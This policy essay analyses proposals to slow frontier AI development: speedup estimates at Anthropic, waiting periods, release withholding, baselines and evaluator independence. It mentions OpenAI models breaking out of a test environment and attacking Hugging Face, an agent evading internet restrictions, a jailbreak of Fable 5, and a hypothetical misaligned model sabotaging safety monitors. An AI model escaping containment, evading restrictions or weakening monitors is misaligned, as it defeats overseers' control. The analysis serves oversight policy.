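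A gain in each researcher's output does not speed up the company's progress by the same factor, because researchers share a limited stock of chips. If progress depends on researchers' output raised to the power 0.3, a figure invented for illustration, a twelvefold gain for everyone makes the company only 2.1 times as fast. The twelvefold gain is also doubtful. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers. METR (2026) had made similar complaints in May about a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, including about its small sample and framing.

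The 26% figure comes from ratings that Anthropic made with its own models. It refers to work that Claude leads under human supervision, so a person may still choose the question and judge the answer. Nathan Calvin includes the figure in a list of complaints about Anthropic, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates Anthropic's data and expects Claude to lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. That may happen, but the last tasks to be automated are probably those that people find hardest to specify or check, and a trend from easier tasks is weak evidence of when they will be automated.

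Other results at Anthropic show the same contrast. In one experiment, nine Claude agents worked for 800 hours in total on an open-ended safety problem where they could measure their own progress. They recovered 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers recovered 23% in a week. Claude's advantage was much narrower in another experiment, where Anthropic compared its choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude did at least as well 51% of the time in November 2025, and this rose to 64% in April 2026.

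The estimate of 1.9 comes closest to the quantity that a policy on the speed of progress needs. METR took it from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The index may overstate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to verify, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. METR's figure includes unreleased models, which makes it higher than the 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's document on the model's abilities and risks. Outsiders would therefore have seen less of the acceleration. As thezvi concedes, one could argue from the released models alone that capability had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise risen at its old speed.

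### Twice as fast as a threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which is met when AI doubles the speed of progress for a sustained period. A rule could use a similar threshold to trigger a longer wait or an outside review, though the events of 2026 show how hard it would be to apply.

In August, Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI was making the company's research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall speedup exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In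 September, Anthropic again found that it had not reached the twofold threshold, and its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 or more.

METR mildly disagreed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it, based on her reading of the findings and the company's policy. McCandlish promised a report on where Anthropic stands.

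Much of the dispute is about the words "from AI". If test scores grow 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI has raised the speed by 0.72, to 1.72 times the old rate. Anthropic is then below the threshold, even though "twice as fast" is a fair summary of METR's result. The same calculation gives 1.4 and 2.4 at the ends of the confidence interval. METR's best estimates therefore match Anthropic's September finding, but the uncertainty is too large to rule out the opposite.

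Requiring a "sustained" doubling makes this problem worse. New models arrive every month or two, so half a year of data contains three to six of them, and one strong model can change the estimate substantially. Progress may have tripled by the time anyone is sure it has doubled. Because the rule has to act in time, a lower trigger, such as 1.5, or one based on the upper end of the interval would be safer, though either would produce more false alarms. In May, METR raised another objection to Anthropic's approach, that the argument in the February report overlooked how much AI could speed up research well before fully automating it. A threshold based on speed at least avoids that mistake.

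### Waiting periods

The limits proposed so far keep the newest models out of AI research for a fixed time and don't depend on measuring the acceleration. Amodei's fourth principle for legislation is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after training, during which companies may not use a frontier model to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could extend it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away.

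Anthropic adopted a shorter version on its own. Its rule, announced on 30 November 2026, requires any new model that advances the frontier to wait 14 days before it helps develop later ones. Safety work is exempt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen the period, and that Amodei thinks even 14 days will stop a new model from starting on its successor immediately.

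AI Futures Project tentatively suggests a much longer wait. Companies could use a model in AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then usually get a model before the company's own researchers could use it for AI research, which reverses the present order and gives society time to respond. The group also mentions a ban on all AI in AI research as the extreme case, and a ceiling on the capability of the models used as a more complicated alternative. A ceiling would deal better with a training run that produces an unexpectedly large jump in capability, because an age limit admits any model to research after nine months, however capable it is.

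To illustrate how much each period would slow research, suppose the frontier gains 28 points a year on some capability scale, and research speed doubles for every 20 points that the assisting model gains. When a nine-month rule takes effect, the newest permitted model is 21 points behind the frontier, so research runs at 2^(−21/20), or 48%, of its former speed. The second column of the table compares each period with the 48 days between two of Anthropic's 2026 releases, on 22 September and 9 November.

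| Waiting period | Multiple of a 48-day interval | Points behind the frontier | Initial loss of research speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.3 | 1.1 | 4% |
| 60 days | 1.3 | 4.6 | 15% |
| 90 days | 1.9 | 6.9 | 21% |
| nine months | 5.7 | 21 | 52% |

With a new model every 48 days, a 14-day wait leaves 34 days in which each model can work on the next one. A wait of 60 days or more keeps each model out of AI research until its successor exists, so no model helps build the next one. The loss of speed in the last column would shrink a little once research slows, because the frontier would then move away from the permitted models less quickly. The loss would be larger in a faster takeoff. If the frontier gained 100 points a year, a 14-day wait would reduce speed by 12% and a 90-day wait would reduce it by 57%.

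Besides limiting speed, a waiting period gives people time to examine a model before it works on the next one. METR took eleven weeks to study acceleration at Anthropic. Although that was a bigger task than testing one model, it suggests that outsiders could finish a serious investigation within 60 to 90 days but could hardly begin one in 14 days.

### When does the clock start?

Release dates are a poor guide to how often new models become available for research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 and had released none when METR published its findings in November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, less than two weeks apart on average, and probably did not train each from scratch in that time. A waiting period that began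 on the release date would miss the models that matter most, because a company could use them internally for months without ever releasing them.

The end of training is a better starting point, but the rule has to define it, because developers keep improving a model with reinforcement learning long after pretraining. A company might declare a model finished in March but keep training it until June. The model would then count as 90 days old despite being much stronger than it was in March. To prevent this, the rule could restart the 90 days whenever further training exceeds a small amount of compute, such as 1% of the original run. The rule would also have to forbid the use of unfinished models in research, because otherwise a company could avoid the wait by never declaring a model finished.

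The phrase "advances the frontier" leaves another gap. Suppose a new model is no more capable than the best existing one but costs a tenth as much to run. The company could then use the same chips to run ten times as many copies for research. This could speed up development considerably, but Anthropic's wording might not require any delay for the new model.

A company could also try to pass a barred new model's abilities to an older, permitted one by training the older model on the new model's solutions to thousands of research problems. This doesn't help if further training restarts the older model's waiting period. Simpler evasions are harder to stop. A researcher could buy access to a competitor's new model, or ask the company's own new model for advice and call it testing. AI Futures Project's proposal would therefore need auditors who can judge whether a model's work amounts to help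 with AI research. The group thinks this is feasible after some trial and error.

### What counts as safety work?

The exemption for safety work is probably the weakest part of Anthropic's rule. No outside body enforces the 14 days, so the company decides what is exempt. Under Amodei's law an agency could decide instead, but Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's essay spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would control it.

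Research on the new model is easy to exempt, and a rule must exempt it, because people can use the waiting period to study the model only if they may run it. The difficulty is research by the new model, where it acts as a programmer or scientist. Some examples show how soon the boundary blurs:

- The model searches the company's systems for security flaws. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues during its training delay, and work like this makes theft harder without making the next model more capable.
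- The model writes hundreds of tests of AI research skill. Evaluators need such tests, but each can also serve as a training task in reinforcement learning.
- The model makes safety experiments run twice as fast on the company's chips. The capabilities team uses the same chips and much of the same software.
- The model develops a training method that makes its successor follow instructions more reliably. This prevents accidents, and customers will pay for it.

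An official would learn more by asking where each project's results go than by asking its purpose, since all four projects have a safety purpose. The law could let a new model do any safety research during the waiting period, provided that nothing it produces is used in training the next model until the period ends. The first project would meet this condition. In the other three, the safety team could use the results immediately, but the capabilities team would have to wait. Auditors could check this partly from the history that companies keep of every change to their code. Chan and colleagues mention a standard proposed by the coding-tool company Cursor for labelling code that AI has written. For this purpose, the standard would have to record which model wrote the code, and it could not trace an idea that a researcher picked up from reading the model's results.

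The exemption also weakens protection against sabotage, which is one of the reasons for waiting. A misaligned model would have its best opportunity for sabotage in safety research, where it might weaken a monitor or report that a flawed method works. Anthropic's rule allows the newest model, which people understand least, to do this work from the first day. The exemption could still be worth the risk if the model's help is valuable enough, but then the company should check the model's safety work more strictly than its other work.

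AI Futures Project would like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop these exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game. As a compromise, it suggests letting new models do safety research only within the share of compute it would set aside for published safety research. Compulsory publication would again discourage people from disguising capabilities research as safety research. Without any exemption, safety researchers could still study the newest model, but the assistants helping them would be nine months older. If those assistants are 21 points less capable, as in the example above, the safety team loses 52% of its speed, the same as the capabilities team.

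## Limiting deployment

A waiting period keeps a new model away from the researchers who would use it to build the next one. Most restrictions that companies and governments imposed in 2026 instead kept models away from the public, while the companies' own staff could usually keep using them. How much these restrictions improve safety depends on where in deployment the danger arises.

"Deployment pace" can refer to three quantities. The first is the release date, when people outside the company can first use a model. The second is internal use before release, which a regulator could measure by its starting date or by the number of copies running. The third is spread, or how much of the economy uses AI, which could be measured as the share of firms that use it or the share of working hours in which it is used.

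In his September essay, Amodei names three dangers: loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Each of them depends mainly on a different one of these quantities. Loss of control depends on internal use, because a model can sabotage work or break out of its environment from the day staff first run it. Misuse depends on release, because criminals need access to a model to misuse it. Economic disruption depends on spread, because a model can't displace workers until employers use it. The match is imperfect, since a thief can misuse an unreleased model and a model can also escape control after release.

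In the July attack on Hugging Face, the harm came from internal use. Nolan reports that the two OpenAI models involved were the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, which OpenAI said it had never intended to release. Both broke out of a test environment inside the company, so delaying their release would not have prevented the attack. OpenAI then limited internal use of the prototype by deactivating and encrypting it and restricting researchers' access.

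### What companies withheld in 2026

| Model | Date | Withheld | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February to June | the whole model | everyone except Anthropic and, from April, its partners in cyber defence |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June to 1 July | both models | all customers, though some US organisations regained Mythos 5 from 26 June |
| GPT-5.6 | early summer | the full rollout | customers outside the permitted tiers |
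| GPT-6 Astra | from 3 September | advanced hacking abilities | everyone except a small group of testers |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | from 28 September | the whole model | the public |
| Some newer Anthropic models | announced 30 November | general release | the public |

In the first case, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic therefore offered it only to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work. The company's safety policy did not require this restriction. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group still gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

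Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show that one model can have two release dates. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to trusted partners. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it blocked access for all users.

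Accounts differ on the reason for the suspension. RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) reports that Amazon had told the government about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that gave access to Mythos 5, and that the White House worried about China's access. According to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers had only got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic also says that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic has an interest in this version, but anyone with Amazon's report could check it by trying the same task on the weaker models. If it is right, the suspension withheld very little that attackers could not get elsewhere.

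A release rule therefore needs a baseline for what attackers can already do. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, are drafting a scale for jailbreaks that includes such a baseline. It scores how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily it can be turned into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if weaker models can produce the same results.

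Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks risky requests, and says it stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. However, it also blocks more harmless programming requests. Suppose 20 of every 10,000 requests come from attackers, and a classifier blocks 99% of those and 3% of the rest. It would block about 20 attacks and 300 harmless requests, so roughly 94% of the requests it blocks would be harmless. Anthropic reduces the disruption by passing blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

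Nolan reports that OpenAI had to postpone the general launch of GPT-5.6 and offer customers different levels of access, because officials had found that the model had abilities like those that led to the restrictions on Anthropic. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported in September that only a small group of testers would get its full hacking abilities. Later that month OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers, and reports that the company wanted to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Such behaviour can also be dangerous inside a company, and halting a rollout does not by itself stop staff from using the model or training its base model further.

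Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic has put off general release of some frontier models until it can better detect and prevent misuse. Anthropic decides when it has met this condition.

A rule such as "no release before 1 June" also has to state who may use the model before then and which abilities each group may use. The US government has had a voluntary security review for advanced models before release since early August, but NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026) describes the review's parameters as unclear.

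### The gap between companies and the public

The main objection to delaying release is that development continues in the meantime, so companies get further ahead of what everyone else can use or study. If the frontier gains r points a year and the public gets each model d years after the company's staff do, the gap is about r × d, so a fixed delay leaves the public further behind as research accelerates. At 14 ECI points a year, a three-month delay produces a gap of 3.5 points. If progress doubles in speed, the gap grows to 7 points.

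Averages can understate the gap after a large jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that Mythos Preview's time horizon was 2.86 doublings longer than that of Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous frontier model, rising from about 12 hours to 87. At one doubling every three months, that is 8.6 months of progress. METR trusts its measurements only up to 16 hours, and the 87 hours are extrapolated well beyond that, so the size of the jump is uncertain.

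However, people can learn what a model can do before they have access to it. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February, and the company published its test results six weeks later, on 7 April. Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June, 15 weeks after the first internal use. For the last nine of those weeks, outsiders could read about what the model could do but could not try it. A law could shorten the six-week wait for test results without changing when the model goes on sale. It could require a company to publish test results within, say, 14 days of a model's first internal use, whether or not the company plans to sell the model. California's summaries of internal risks are slower than that, since they are quarterly, and they go to the state.

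Publishing results would not stop a company from benefiting from its head start. *Concerning Macrostrategic Implications of Fable 5 Export*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Mythos made Anthropic's research 1.55 times as fast. If that held for all 15 weeks, the company did about 23 weeks' worth of research in that time. The post also claims that Anthropic deliberately weakened Fable 5's machine-learning abilities to stop competitors from using it to speed up their own research, and later switched to less controversial methods. If so, the company kept for itself the ability most relevant to recursive self-improvement, though someone who wants slower progress everywhere might welcome the restriction because fewer companies would have the faster tools.

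For anyone worried mainly about loss of control, most of the caution came at the wrong stage, because the precautions before internal use were much lighter than those before release. Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before it let staff use an early version of Mythos Preview widely, while the public waited 15 weeks. The review, the first of its kind at the company, was meant to guard against damage to Anthropic's systems. Anthropic considers the model its best aligned so far, but early internal versions took some problematic actions, and the company found faults in its safety processes only after using the model.

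The June export order did apply inside Anthropic. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the order also covered its foreign employees. But the order restricted people by nationality, not by what they did with the model, so an American employee could still have used Mythos 5 to design its successor, while a British colleague could not have used it to test the safeguards.

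### What a delay can still achieve

The reply to the objection is that a delay limits misuse and gives defenders time, even if the company's own research speeds ahead. How much the delay helps depends on what defenders do with the time. Suppose a new model can find 3,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and the organisations with early access repair 150 a week. After a delay of 15 weeks, 750 flaws remain for attackers. If another company releases an equally capable model after eight weeks, 1,800 remain at that point. If nobody outside the company has early access, all 3,000 remain, and the delay has only postponed the attacks. A delay meant to help defenders should therefore come with early access for them, as Anthropic arranged for Mythos Preview.

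This reasoning works well for software, where a repair can permanently remove a weakness, but less well for biological weapons, because laboratories cannot patch people's immune systems in 15 weeks. Against biological weapons, better safeguards may matter more than a head start. In his second essay, Amodei likewise ties misuse to developers' safeguards and how they test them, and loss of control partly to whether developers will hold a model back when something looks wrong.

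Withholding a model also puts the company at a disadvantage. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's claim that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos from February to June. That is plausible if the lead refers to the models companies sell. Anthropic's lead in the models it has built may not have shrunk, because its researchers had Mythos throughout. The loss was mostly commercial, although lost revenue can eventually slow research by leaving less money for chips.

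Elon Musk would accept a gap between the capabilities companies have and those they release. Responding to Amodei's September essay, he said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India. In July, according to the headline of Fortune's *Elon Musk says rival AI labs should peer review frontier models*, he had proposed that rival laboratories review one another's frontier models before release, with government as a last resort. If he is right about research, withholding capabilities may be the only slowdown available. It would reduce misuse but do little about an accident inside a laboratory. Peer review would inform competitors about a model that the public has not seen, but a review just before release would come too late to affect months of internal use.

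The nine-month rule proposed by AI Futures Project would put public release ahead of use in AI research, which the group calls a "negative internal-public gap". If we assume for simplicity that Mythos's training ended on 24 February, researchers could have used the model for AI research from 24 November, 24 weeks after its June release. The rule guarantees this order only if release comes within nine months of the end of training. If a government combined the rule with a one-year delay before release, researchers would again be ahead of the public, by three months.

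### Spread through the economy

Release dates are an even weaker control on the disruption of work. According to the Census Bureau, about 18% of US firms used AI in November 2025 and about 22% in July 2026. Adoption rose by an average of half a percentage point a month over that period, while Anthropic built and withheld Mythos Preview, then released, suspended and restored Fable 5. At that rate, adoption would not reach 50% of firms until early 2031.

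Most firms that had not adopted AI by July 2026 could have bought a capable older model long before. Their reasons for waiting, such as cost, habit or a lack of suitable staff, would not disappear because a better model came out. A ban on new releases would not stop adoption. If the ban had begun in July 2026 and adoption had continued at the same rate, 28% of firms would have been using AI a year later, all with existing models.

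The Census figures don't measure changes in how firms use AI. A firm that drafts a few emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has automated its whole customer service department. A company that already buys AI can switch to a new model within days, so a release may affect it quickly even though the share of firms using AI barely changes. To judge disruption, a policy would need a second measure, such as the share of working hours in which employees use AI or the number of tasks that firms have fully automated.

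A rule meant to slow capabilities could even speed up the spread of AI. In the earlier example, a company with a million chips used 600,000 for research and training, which left 400,000 for customers. AI Futures Project's rule that 70% of compute must serve outside customers would require it to use at least 700,000 for them, an increase of 75%. The company would probably have to cut prices to find enough buyers. People who fear misaligned superintelligence may consider that a good tradeoff. But the rule could make matters worse for a government that wants to give workers time to adjust, and that government would need a separate limit on how quickly employers hand work over to AI.

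## Setting the baseline and choosing the judge

Whatever quantity a policy limits, "slower" is a comparison between two speeds, and most proposals state only one. Soon after the July 2026 statement, Dean Ball explained that he and most of the signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this with approval in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a post on his blog thezvi. Ball's remark makes sense only if he expects progress to become even faster without intervention.

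### Four baselines

A proposal can judge a change against any of four baselines:

- Today's rate is the speed at which the quantity changes when the policy begins.
- The past trend is its average speed over a stated earlier period.
- A company's plan is what the company intended to do, and when.
- The counterfactual is an estimate of what would have happened without the policy.

Suppose the frontier gained 7 points a year on some capability index over the past five years and gains 14 a year now. The leading companies' plans imply a gain of 35 points next year. Forecasters who expect AI to take over much of the research predict 56. A government then introduces a policy, and the frontier gains 28 points that year.

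| Baseline | Points a year | How a gain of 28 points compares |
|---|---|---|
| Past trend | 7 | four times as fast |
| Today's rate | 14 | twice as fast |
| Companies' plans | 35 | 20% slower |
| Counterfactual | 56 | half as fast |

All four descriptions are accurate. Ball's slowdown is the kind in the last row, and a voter who hears "slowdown" probably imagines something below the second row.

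Forecasts can make the difference far larger. The economist Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects fully automated research to bring a leap like the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 at least once a day. Such a leap now takes three to six months. A policy that allowed one leap a week would cut progress to a seventh of his forecast, but progress would still be 13 to 26 times as fast as it is now. If research never exceeded one leap a week, the policy would restrict nothing.

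The counterfactual is the right baseline for judging whether a policy had any effect, but nobody can observe it, and whoever forecasts the fastest progress without the policy can claim the largest slowdown. The past trend is public, so no company can alter it, although the drafter can pick a convenient period, as with METR's three doubling times. Today's rate is hard to determine, and it changes. If a law resets the baseline every January to the previous year's rate and allows an excess of 20%, the permitted rate can rise from 14 points a year to 35 in five years without anyone breaking the law.

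A drafter can use one baseline to set the limit and another to evaluate it. The limit should be a fixed number taken from measurements published before the law passes. To judge later whether it was worth having, a government could collect forecasts before the limit takes effect from several people with no stake in the answer, then compare the outcome with the forecasts.

A company's own plan is the most precise of the four baselines because it can include an exact date, but it is also the easiest to manipulate because the company writes it.

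### Anthropic's delay

The slowdown that Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 used this baseline. Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next model in November and would now start in January, at least six weeks late. Without exact dates, a delay from November to January could be as long as 13 weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the decision, and that Amodei will extend the delay if safety progress by January doesn't satisfy the company.

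Anthropic delayed only the start of one pretraining run. Smaller research went on, and a delay in pretraining doesn't by itself prevent reinforcement learning on existing models. The company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it is moving more than 100 employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety projects, on top of the dozens it had already moved from its reinforcement-learning, pretraining and inference teams. It has also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and it now assesses the safety of major algorithmic advances before using them in training. These changes could slow capabilities work more than the missed start date does, but their effect is harder to express in weeks.

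Investors had heard of a delay five weeks earlier. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, said the company had put off pretraining a new base model by over a month, and listed this among the risks to the business. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) says the purpose was to protect the weights and other intellectual property from theft, and reports Anthropic's warning that such delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors. Amodei's essay seems to describe the same delay but gives quite a different impression of it, adding alignment as a second purpose and presenting the company's actions as first steps towards the law he wants. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had read the prospectus as ruling out pacing by Anthropic alone, apart from its embedded evaluators.

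Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day when pretraining begins. Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment are good enough to start. Tech Trenches still believes that the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That is reasonable, and the legal risk makes the prospectus the best public evidence for the delay, but it doesn't establish that the original date was realistic. If a company plans to start on 1 November but can't do so until its new chips arrive in mid-December, it can announce a six-week delay for safety and start no later than it would have anyway.

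A genuine delay relative to a company's plan can still be faster than its past pace. Suppose a company has always started a new base model ten months after the last one. It plans to start the next one after six months but waits seven and a half. That interval is 25% longer than planned but 25% shorter than usual.

A company that wants outsiders to believe in a delay could give an auditor its schedule before changing it. If the schedule is too sensitive to share, the company could instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the schedule that doesn't reveal its contents but no longer matches if anyone changes a word. The company could later show an auditor that the schedule had existed on the day the hash was published. The auditor would still have to compare the schedule with chip deliveries and staffing to see whether it was feasible.

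### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed down twice in the months before Anthropic's announcement. On 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, it said it had paused for two weeks any reinforcement learning meant for deployment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. In September, OpenAI stopped a training run in which an agent had got around internet restrictions, then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models.

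| Slowdown | What stopped | Baseline | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models, for two weeks | work in progress | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | the start of its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | an unpublished schedule | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, September | training, evaluation and inference with tools for its most capable models | work in progress | OpenAI |
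| Anthropic, November to January | the start of pretraining for its next model | an unpublished schedule | Anthropic, and METR's staff there if they saw the schedule |

An auditor can more easily verify that a company has stopped work in progress than that it has postponed a start. With access to computing records, the auditor could see chips working on a training run one day and not the next, without knowing the company's plans. OpenAI's September pause would therefore have been fairly easy to verify, but OpenAI had no embedded assessors until November.

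Accounts of that pause disagree on its cause. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, traces it to an incident on 20 September. The Associated Press ties it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, so both the start and the end of the pause depend on the company's own judgement.

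Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the companies' temporary changes a good first step. He told Fortune (2026) that the frontier needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions to slow down. He also thought the companies had not yet used the time for serious preventative controls. A company could satisfy his demand for pacing by publishing an exact schedule of pauses and still do no safety work during them.

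### Thresholds that companies write for themselves

In many cases, companies also decide what should trigger a slowdown. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out AI Safety Levels (ASL) with increasingly strict safeguards. The company promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy, which Anthropic had revised that month, still didn't publicly define ASL-4.

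Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated, and that a revision in October 2024 had changed what the levels meant. It later added that the current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete accepted this but pointed out that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests to show that a model was getting close to the thresholds. The new policy didn't include these in detail. The main list of changes on Anthropic's website didn't mention the removal of the promise, although a linked document with tracked changes did.

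Anthropic denies that it can change the policy at any time. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission. The procedure is real, but everyone involved is part of the company's own governance. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

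In an August 2026 letter that Mowshowitz reproduces, Senator Bernie Sanders told the heads of Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI to keep earlier promises. Anthropic's 2023 policy had committed it to pause whenever its ability to build larger models outstripped its safety procedures. But Anthropic weakened that promise in February, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it would "halt further development" of a model with "critical" capabilities until strong safeguards were in place. When it thought GPT-6 Astra might have reached this level, it locked the model down and took further precautions, but still planned to release it soon. Sanders thought it was time to stop. OpenAI could answer that its precautions were the strong safeguards it had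 promised. No outsider can settle the question, because OpenAI wrote the condition and judges whether it has met it.

Some revisions are sensible, as Obsolete concedes. People who set a threshold in 2023 knew little about the models of 2026, and a company that could never correct a mistake might avoid making promises. A company could keep this flexibility by applying each revision only to models whose training begins, say, at least six months after the revision is published. It could then fix a bad threshold, but it couldn't move one that a finished model was about to cross.

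### One model with two scores

Someone who can choose the measurement doesn't need to move the threshold. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working memory.

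A harness is the software around a model that lets it act. OpenAI explains that the harness can change how a model uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. Under a rule that required a safety review at 80%, Astra would have needed a review with one harness but not with the other.

The choice can also distort an estimate of how fast scores are rising. The foundation measured the previous leader, Claude Opus 5, at 30.2% on 24 July. With the standard harness, which the foundation treats as the like-for-like comparison, the best score rose by 32.5 points in 41 days. Comparing Opus 5's score with Astra's higher one would give a rise of nearly 70 points and make progress look more than twice as fast.

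The standard harness is fairer for ranking models, because every company's model gets the same help. For a safety limit, the higher score is probably more relevant, since a criminal or a company's own researchers would use whichever harness worked best. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, but under a legal limit of 80% the company would have a strong reason to prefer the lower score, 62.7%. A law that relies on a benchmark should specify the harness and give someone other than the developer the power to change it. The benchmark's owner could have that power, but then a private foundation would be making legally binding decisions without being accountable to voters.

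### Should the industry pace itself?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei means what he writes. But he objects that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares, and he argues that Amodei's concern for safety comes second to commercial ambition because it never delayed the share sale. In his view, the proposals in the September essay all benefit Anthropic, because they would require competitors to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already has, and Anthropic could revise them whenever they got in its way.

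Karpf's main target is the embedded evaluator, a role Amodei compares to the bank supervisors who work inside some financial institutions. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the law requires it, under threat of large fines. He expects voluntary evaluators to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts before the energy company collapsed. He also sees a conflict of interest in their pay. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who does the same work alongside its staff for a fifth as much will eventually apply for one of those jobs, and may hesitate to write a harsh report on a future employer. If the evaluators earn as much as the staff, the money has to come from people with an interest in the company's success.

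Some of this fits METR badly, because METR takes no money from AI companies and is funded by donations from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. But METR depends on access. The writer SE Gyges, whom Karpf quotes, complains that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has there. An evaluator that expects to lose its access after a hostile report has a motive to soften the report, even if no AI company pays it.

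Other assessors have closer commercial ties. Faculty, one of Anthropic's evaluators, is the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing safeguards together. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models and is one of OpenAI's assessors, reportedly turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it for over $5 billion. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the refusal as a good sign about Goodfire's motives, though he thinks its assignment looks a lot like contract work.

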